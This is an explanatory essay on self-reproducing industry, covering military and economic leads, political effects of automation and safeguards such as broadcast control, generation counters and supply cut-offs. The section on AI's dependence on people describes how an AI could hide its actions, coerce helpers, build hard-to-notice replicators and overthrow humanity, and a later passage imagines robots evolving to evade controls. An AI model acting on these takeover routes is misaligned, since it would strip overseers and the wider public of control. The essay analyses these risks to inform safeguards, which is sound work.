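A lead in factories takes time to become a lead in weapons. With yearly doubling, the leader has four times its rival's output after two years but only about 11% more weapons. If both countries keep doubling for another three years, the leader will have twice as many weapons as its rival. It could arm faster by giving weapons a larger share of output, but that would leave fewer machines to build new ones. Existing stocks would therefore decide a short war, but factories would matter more in a longer one.

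Older weapons can also lose their value. A speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion says that Ukraine, without a navy, disabled Russia's Black Sea Fleet by using drones that cost several thousand dollars against equipment worth millions. Ukraine could also expand drone production and repair drones in the field. This supports the view that industrial capacity brings military power, because large numbers of cheap weapons overcame an expensive fleet. But Ukraine had the smaller economy, so a country that is behind could use the same methods to hold off the leader.

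Better technology might give the leader a more decisive advantage than having more machines. Davidson and MacAskill suggest in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output, but they also invented a great deal in that time. A country that doubled its output by copying existing factories would have more equipment without those 30 years of technological progress. The comparison works only if research speeds up along with production.

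Nuclear weapons could offset even a large industrial lead if enough of them survived a first strike for the lagging state to retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear strategy, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI could make one state unrivalled if it undermined this ability, but they consider it an open question whether it will. Some theorists think AI could undermine it by finding all of a rival's weapons. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could put deterrence at risk. Factories could also weaken a rival's ability to retaliate by making sensors and interceptors in huge numbers, but having four times as many tanks would not protect a city from even one nuclear missile that got through.

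A rival might also attack the factories. Destroying half of the leader's industry sets it back by one doubling time, which is four years in the slowest case in the table and four months in the fastest. Sabotage therefore works much better against slow growth than against fast growth, unless the rival can hit something scarce. If all the chips came from a few plants, losing those plants could stop growth no matter how many robots survived.

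A rival that means to attack has a reason to do it early, because the target keeps growing. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to others. Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang have proposed that great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack one another's projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and reassurance instead.

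### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

If two economies keep growing at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by the same factor. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay by Davidson, considers whether the leader could instead keep pulling away until it produced more than 99% of world output, without attacking anyone. For this to happen, growth would have to speed up as an economy got larger. The essay uses the formula

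Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k is a constant. Suppose two isolated economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, and the larger one initially grows by 10% a year. After nine years their outputs are 600 and 100, so the larger one's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%. A year later its output would be infinite, so something else would have to limit growth before then.

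Binder's estimates don't include this effect. With fixed production methods, a larger economy grows no faster than a smaller one. The leader would grow faster than other countries only if its size also gave it better technology that they couldn't copy quickly.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the world, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (The calculation presumably uses the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, since a quarter can't rise eightfold.) But Britain's rise took generations. The United States and its allies already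 produce more than half of world output, so an alliance could more plausibly outgrow the rest of the world than a single country could.

No country makes everything it needs, and Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut a country's output to a third of its previous level. Recovering would take 1.6 doublings, or about 19 months if the economy doubled every year and more than six years if it doubled every four. A leading country whose economy doubled quickly might accept the loss, or it might separate from its trading partners gradually. Members of a winning alliance would also have to trust one another, since a majority of them could later outgrow the rest in the same way.

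Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. Other countries can study the products they buy, and the leader's companies would want to sell to them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by helping factories in countries such as Germany build robots than by refusing. Davidson therefore thinks one country could outgrow the rest only if its government made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. That might happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips, or if a small group seized power.

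In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader replies that copying happens at human speed. If AI made progress 100 times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress, and engineers who took a year to understand a product would be copying something long obsolete. Davidson answers that the followers would have AI too, even if somewhat worse. Davidson eventually accepts that the leader could win if it gained more than half of the world's useful equipment within about six months of the burst in AI progress, but doubts that equipment could double in less than three months that early.

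Davidson is right to doubt it, given how long the first doubling would take with current methods. A speaker in an interview posted by Tom Reed points out that a few months' lead in research is worth little if production takes two years. Automated manufacturing would make a short lead more valuable.

A single company would find it harder still. Davidson supposes that a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion:

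$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

This assumes the equipment doubles every month. If it doubled every year, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would take 8.6 years to reach $400 trillion, even if no one else grew.

A lead on Earth might be temporary, because followers could catch up once technology and resources reached their limits. But far more energy is available in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches Earth. Davidson suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system while it was still ahead.

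### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian states might expand industry faster than democracies, because they can save more of their income and impose fewer rules on builders. They name China and Saudi Arabia as countries that are willing and able to build quickly. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such states could come to dominate industry even if they don't develop AGI first.

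The growth estimates suggest that they could. Suppose both economies could grow at 0.80 a year if they reinvested everything. A democracy starts two years early but reinvests half, so it grows at 0.40. An authoritarian state reinvests four-fifths and grows at 0.64. It catches up 3.3 years after it starts:

(0.40 × 2) / (0.64 − 0.40) ≈ 3.3 years

The saving rates are only assumptions. Democracies can also invest heavily when they feel threatened, as the United States did in the Second World War, and an authoritarian government could waste its higher savings on the wrong factories.

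Lind (2025), in *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, argues that China has combined political control with selective economic openness and now ranks among the ten most innovative economies. Lind concludes that this disproves the once widespread scholarly belief that authoritarian rule would prevent innovation. China's large industrial base is probably a bigger advantage than its form of government, since most authoritarian states have no comparable base.

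According to Davidson and colleagues, industrial growth would still spread power more widely than rapid improvement in AI software would. A few companies own most of the best AI, but many countries and firms own the mines, power stations and factories that an industrial explosion would need.

### What citizens could lose

Automation could also change how governments treat their people. Binder argues that rulers have had to answer to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did the work and the fighting, rulers would no longer need citizens for either. Rulers who live off oil can already ignore their people, and Binder warns that "full automation could make every state a petrostate".

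Binder gives no evidence for this comparison, but political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil makes states less democratic. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that many of these countries were authoritarian before they found oil. They followed countries over much longer periods, some since 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the harmful effect appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies.

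If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who owns the automated factories. A government that owned them would resemble an oil state more closely than one that had to tax many private owners. Institutions matter too, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

The United Arab Emirates complicates Binder's argument. On a Forethought podcast, the economist Samuel Hammond treats the country as a preview of how governments might work once goods are plentiful, though a listener thought the episode gave too little attention to its guest workers. Those workers do most of the country's work but have almost no say in how it is run, while citizens receive generous benefits. Being useful to a government is therefore not enough to give people power over it. But oil states still need many workers, and sometimes soldiers. A fully automated state would need neither,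 so it could ignore people more completely than any oil state can.

Faster growth would leave citizens less time to protect themselves. If automated industry started at 1% of the size of the rest of the economy, and the rest didn't grow, the two would be the same size after 6.6 doublings. That would take 27 years if the doubling time were four years, 6.6 years if it were one year, and 2.2 years if it were four months. In the slowest case, voters could settle who owns the machines over several elections while people still did most of the work, but in the fastest, they might not get to vote before automated industry caught up.

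### How long would AI depend on people?

AI systems need people too, because people run the power stations and chip factories that keep them going. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND writes that to cause human extinction, an AI would need that objective, control of key physical systems, the ability to win people's help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep going without people. Machines that reproduced quickly would give an AI that last ability sooner. Forethought therefore expects a faster industrial explosion to bring forward the date when AI could overthrow humanity.

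The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. It would have to repair its power supply, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do this work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when this might happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

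Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Suppose the number is 30 million, and that each robot could replace one person. Companies have made roughly 60,000 humanoids since the start of 2025, so the number of robots would have to double nine times. That would take 36 years if the doubling time is four years, nine years if it is one year, and three years if it is four months.

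The calculation assumes that the robots can do the work, which Lee doubts. He points to robots' hands, their frequent breakdowns, and jobs such as climbing telephone poles and crawling through tight spaces to connect cables. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what those workers know isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such work because automating it would be profitable. Lee expects that making at least 100 million robots will take 10 to 20 years once a good enough one exists. If production starts from one prototype, the number of robots would have to double every four and a half to nine months, so even Lee's forecast includes rapid multiplication.

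An AI might also take power long before it could survive without people. Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues similarly, in reply to Vermeer, that an AI already in control could order some people to act against others and would have no need to hurry. An AI's dependence on people therefore protects them better against extinction than against losing control. That protection weakens as the AI needs fewer people. Cotra notes that if an AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand helpers, it could rely on coercion or willing defectors.

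The opposing view is that people would see the danger coming, because mines, power stations and chip factories are large and take months or years to build. Cotra suggests tracking how many people AI production still needs, and watching for any attempt by an AI to become more self-sufficient. Lee would watch humanoid robots, because he expects companies to keep using specialised machines with human helpers as long as people remain essential. If automated industry had a tenth of the capacity that AI needed to survive without people, people would have 13 years left to act at a doubling time of four years, 3.3 years at one year, and 13 months at four months.

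Even with warning, people might not act, because the construction might not look like a threat. Companies would be building the factories openly, for profit, and a country that stopped would fall behind those that didn't. Cotra also expects a period when nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are essential. She thinks a very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and develop microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which would be much harder to notice than a steel mill.

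## Can reproduction be kept under control?

Control over self-reproducing machines could fail in three ways. Machines might keep copying themselves after their owners wanted them to stop. Their design might drift over generations until they did something nobody intended. Or a person, a government or an AI might multiply them on purpose, against everyone else's wishes. Engineers have fairly good safeguards against accidents, at least for machines that are meant to stay the same. Deliberate multiplication is harder to prevent, and some of those safeguards give more power to whoever controls the machines.

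### Broadcast control

A self-reproducing machine doesn't have to carry a full set of instructions for making another, as von Neumann's does. In broadcast control, a central computer keeps the instructions and sends them step by step to many simpler machines, which act on each signal without storing the plan. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, where the nucleus sends genetic messages to as many as ten million ribosomes.

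If machines need an outside signal to copy themselves, copying stops when the signal stops, and a stolen machine can't reproduce. This works only if every machine is built to stop when it loses the signal. Freitas and Merkle cite the rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots, which require each robot to cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its signal.

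Broadcast control makes each machine simpler and lets the operator switch them all to a new product at once. But the machines depend on the transmitter, so its failure could halt them all. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that local control is more robust and easier to expand. Controlling machines on Mars from Earth would also involve delays, since a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive.

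Feynman's Autofac would unintentionally come close to broadcast control, because its AI would run mostly in a remote data centre. But this safeguard depends on the machines being too simple to copy themselves without instructions. A robot with a capable AI on board might work out how to build a copy on its own. To keep control, the operator would have to keep both the AI and the plans in the data centre.

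None of this helps if whoever controls the instructions misuses them. The owner, or an AI that had taken over the central computer, could command every machine at once. Encrypting the signals would keep out thieves but not the owner. Requiring two organisations to approve each round of copying would offer some protection, but it would slow decisions.

### Imported parts and unusual feedstock

The vitamins that limit a colony's growth can also make it safer. Freitas and Merkle describe gut bacteria that can't make thymidine, a component of DNA, because their designers removed the gene for it. The bacteria survive in the gut, which supplies thymidine, but die within 72 hours elsewhere. A machine could depend on a part or fuel that doesn't exist in nature, so that it could copy itself only where somebody supplied that part or fuel. Zyvex's tiny assembly arms would combine this safeguard with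 broadcast control, since their parts, power and instructions would all come from outside.

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben propose two such switches for Ellery's lunar machines. The first is the supply of salt, which the machines would import from Earth because the Moon has very little sodium or chlorine. Without salt, they couldn't make silicone plastics, clear glass or some of their magnets. The second is the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid metal, which a depot at the Moon's south pole would control.

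If different organisations ran the two supplies, either could stop the growth on its own. This would protect people against one bad controller better than a single transmitter would, though not against two that worked together. Growth would be slower, though, because the depots would become bottlenecks as the number of machines rose. Whether the method works also depends on the place. Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars.

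### Limits on the number of generations

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) describes a third safeguard, which needs no transmitter or supplier. It is modelled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Telomeres lose 50 to 200 units of DNA each time a human cell divides, and the cell stops dividing after about 50 divisions.

A machine could carry a counter that falls by one each time it makes a copy, and give the copy the same lower number. One machine that started at 20 could then produce a colony of at most 2²⁰ machines, or about a million. Both counters have to fall, because if only the copy's did, the original could keep making copies until it wore out.

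The counter doesn't slow growth until the colony reaches its limit, but it can fail in the way that leads to cancer. In 85–90% of human tumours, the cells produce an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres. Suppose a colony of Autofacs stops at a million machines, except for one whose counter is stuck and whose copies inherit the fault. At five weeks per copy, that machine would have a million descendants after 100 weeks. People would have almost two years to find them, but only if they kept checking the machines after the rest of the colony stopped copying itself.

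A counter also can't stop the person who sets it from making more machines, since raising the starting number by ten allows a thousand times as many. "Terminator" genes, a similar safeguard meant to stop genetically modified crops from spreading, have had only limited success, according to Freitas and Merkle.

### Grey goo

The best-known fear of runaway copying concerns molecular machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (reprinted in Freitas and Merkle). This scenario became known as grey goo.

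According to Freitas and Merkle, Drexler's own design had become a tabletop factory by 1992, full of specialised arms that could not copy themselves. Public alarm nevertheless grew after the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about self-replicating technologies in *Wired* in April 2000. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed avoiding the danger by using fairly large, self-contained factories under central control.

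In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that efficient manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A machine that reproduced in the wild would have to move around, protect itself, carry its own instructions, break down whatever it found into usable chemicals, and build copies from them. A machine in a factory receives pure chemicals, power and instructions, so it can be simpler and do one job well. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, compares such a machine taken out of its factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that fear of runaway replicators had diverted attention from more serious issues, such as strategic competition.

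The argument makes an accident unlikely, because nobody would build a free-living replicator by mistake if it was harder to design and worked less well. It doesn't rule out a deliberate attempt, and Jacobstein accepts that a determined group could build one as a weapon, though with considerable difficulty. Drexler's factory might also copy itself as a whole, so rapid multiplication would be possible even without grey goo.

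Larger machines would threaten the environment by taking up land rather than by digesting forests. A colony of a billion Autofacs and their windmills would cover most of Baffin Island. Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" only if it can't evolve and doesn't compete with living things for resources. The colony would fail that test even if every machine worked perfectly, because it would compete for land.

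### Accidental drift

Evolution by natural selection needs copying, inheritance and variation. Engineers can remove nearly all the variation if the instructions are digital. Before building a copy, a machine can calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole set of instructions, and stop if it differs from the correct value.

A 32-bit checksum misses about one random error in 4.3 billion. If a colony makes a billion copies and one in a thousand has an error in its instructions, the chance that the checksum misses at least one of these million errors is about one in 4,300. A 64-bit checksum reduces that chance to about one in 18 trillion. The checking equipment could also fail, but this would let an error through only if the same machine also had faulty instructions.

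An error that did get through would probably break the machine. Freitas and Merkle quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that living things evolved through countless small changes that worked. Engineers make much larger changes, so a small random change to their designs is unlikely to produce another working machine.

The main exception is a physical fault that copies itself. A badly made robot arm might build other arms with the same defect even if its instructions were perfect, and a checksum wouldn't detect the defect. Checking an Autofac's tools against imported steel blocks would catch errors in size, but not faults that nobody had thought to measure.

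Machines could also change by learning, even if their instructions stayed the same. Feynman wants every Autofac to benefit from the answers people give to one. If one machine learned to save time by skipping safety checks, the same system could spread that habit to the whole colony. Ellery and Eiben would prevent this by fixing the settings of each machine's controller in advance, and by letting machines receive signals but not send them to one another. Machines under these rules couldn't learn from experience. A colony that needed to learn could instead send each lesson to a central office for testing before other machines used it.

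### Robots that are meant to evolve

Evolutionary robotics needs variation, so its designers can't use these methods to prevent change. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) describe three risks. Robots might multiply until they used up local resources, as locusts do. Selection might favour harmful ways of doing a job, such as cutting up car tyres to get rubber. Robots might also become so much more capable than people that they made people's decisions for them. The first two wouldn't require great intelligence, since many cooperating robots could do serious damage even if they were only as intelligent as animals.

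Their main proposal is to allow reproduction only in a central facility. Its staff could inspect each new design before building it, limit the number of robots made per day and test each one before release. A kill switch would shut down production and so halt evolution. In 2011 Eiben and colleagues had also called for a "freeze switch", which would stop evolution once the robots were good enough but let them keep working.

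Shutting the facility wouldn't remove robots that had already left it. Central production also prevents exponential growth, as Ellery and Eiben concede, because the robots can't add to the facility's capacity. Current research projects lose nothing from this restriction. Their robots can't build anything, so switching off the printer and assembly arm already stops reproduction.

If robots could influence their own reproduction, evolution would favour any that evaded the controls. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues think robots are very unlikely to find a way to reproduce outside the facility. The researchers consider it more realistic that robots would stop sharing data about themselves, and suggest compulsory recorders like those on aircraft. Robots might also evolve large eyes or appealing sounds that made people reluctant to switch them off. Some people might object to the kill switch on principle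 if they came to see the robots as a form of life.

### What could outsiders withhold?

An owner who wants more machines can disable most built-in limits. To stop the machines from multiplying, other people would then have to cut off something the machines need and the owner can't make. The table shows the main possibilities for a colony of Autofacs.

| Supply | Effect of cutting it off | How the owner could avoid this |
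|---|---|---|
| AI services | Stops all the machines almost at once | Run a copy of the AI on its own servers |
| Chips | Stops new machines once stocks run out | Stockpile chips, use simpler ones or build chip factories |
| Grid electricity | Stops all the machines almost at once | Build windmills or solar panels |
| Steel from large mills | Stops new machines once stocks run out | Build its own mills |

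Nearly every method in the last column raises closure, so a system that makes more of what it needs is also harder to stop. Some of these steps would be visible. A million Autofacs would draw 3 GW, about the output of three large power stations, and inspectors could count steel mills and chip factories. They would find it harder to tell whether a mill was supplying a runaway colony or an ordinary carmaker.

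Restricting most imported parts would be a poor way to control reproduction. RepRap's *Vitamin*, a list of parts the printer can't make, includes bolts, grease, wiring, motors and standard chips. These have so many makers and users that nobody could keep them from one buyer for long. Advanced chips are easier to restrict because so few companies can make them or the machines that print them.

Stockpiles weaken this control too. A colony that had stored seven kits of imported parts per Autofac could still grow eightfold after its supplier cut it off. At Feynman's rate, this would take 15 weeks. Higher closure makes stockpiling easier. If the colony could make its own lubricant, each kit would shrink from almost 5 kg to about 1.2 kg, and the same warehouse could hold 28 kits per machine, enough for the colony to grow 29-fold. The 28,000 kits for a thousand Autofacs would weigh about 34 tonnes,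 which a few lorries could carry.

Outsiders would therefore have the most influence before the colony had its own windmills and steel mills. A large country that automated its whole industrial network would be much harder to stop, because it might already make most of what it needed.

### Would restraint last?

Governments could agree to limit self-reproducing industry. Binder expects regulation to slow it down, but thinks stopping it would be very hard because automated factories could be built almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable, so someone would allow them. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have far more industry. Even if both agreed, they would have to keep the technology out of every other country for as long as the agreement lasted.

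Jacobstein made a similar argument about molecular machines in 2006. A ban that was 99.99% effective could leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it, and large-scale violations of the treaty against biological weapons began almost immediately. But Jacobstein also accepted that controls on nuclear weapons have been partly effective for decades. The scarcity of nuclear material helped those controls, but carbon, the main ingredient of many proposed molecular machines, is plentiful, and so is iron.

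The nuclear example shows that an imperfect agreement can still be useful. A single hidden molecular weapon might be dangerous at once, but a small country that broke an agreement on factories would need time to expand its industry. If it started with 1% as much industry as everyone else combined, catching up would take almost seven years if its output doubled every year, and a little over two if it doubled every four months. The others could use that time to cut off its supply of chips or start building again.

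How long restraint lasts also depends on how much countries must give up for it. If Phoenix and Drexler are right, they would lose almost nothing by banning free-living replicators, because factories work better. Requiring central control would mean giving up some speed and independence. Limiting growth would mean giving up far more. At the growth rates Binder estimates, a country that halved its rate would be half the size of a rival that started out equal after about two years. Binder's argument is therefore convincing against a permanent ban on automated industry, but much less so against safety rules that hardly slow it down.

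### Guidelines and law

The most detailed rules specifically for artificial replicators come from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. They grew out of a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, whose participants, according to the institute, included Drexler and Merkle. Under the June 2000 version, artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The rules also discouraged evolution and called for encrypted instructions, records of copying, and built-in safeguards such as broadcast control, imported vitamins and dates after which a device would stop working.

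The Foresight guidelines were voluntary. They were modeled on the rules that the US National Institutes of Health issued for genetic engineering in the 1970s, which many privately funded researchers followed even though they didn't have to. Zyvex, where Freitas and Merkle then worked, became the first company to support the Foresight guidelines. By 2004 Jacobstein had rewritten them as scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. In the 2006 draft, Jacobstein suggested that later versions might lead to inspections, insurance requirements and legal penalties, but warned that very strict rules could drive research underground.

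Freitas and Merkle wanted to go further by having national and international law prohibit any replicator that wasn't inherently safe. In 2003, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines needed standards or guidelines, including for their release into nature. The final law narrowed the study to whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible, and the National Research Council answered that question in *A Matter of Size*.

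The Foresight guidelines were written for molecular machines. Applied to larger machines, their first principle would allow an Autofac that depended on deliveries of steel and chips, but forbid a colony that could build and power itself entirely from local rock and wind, which is what the designers of the most ambitious self-reproducing systems are trying to achieve.
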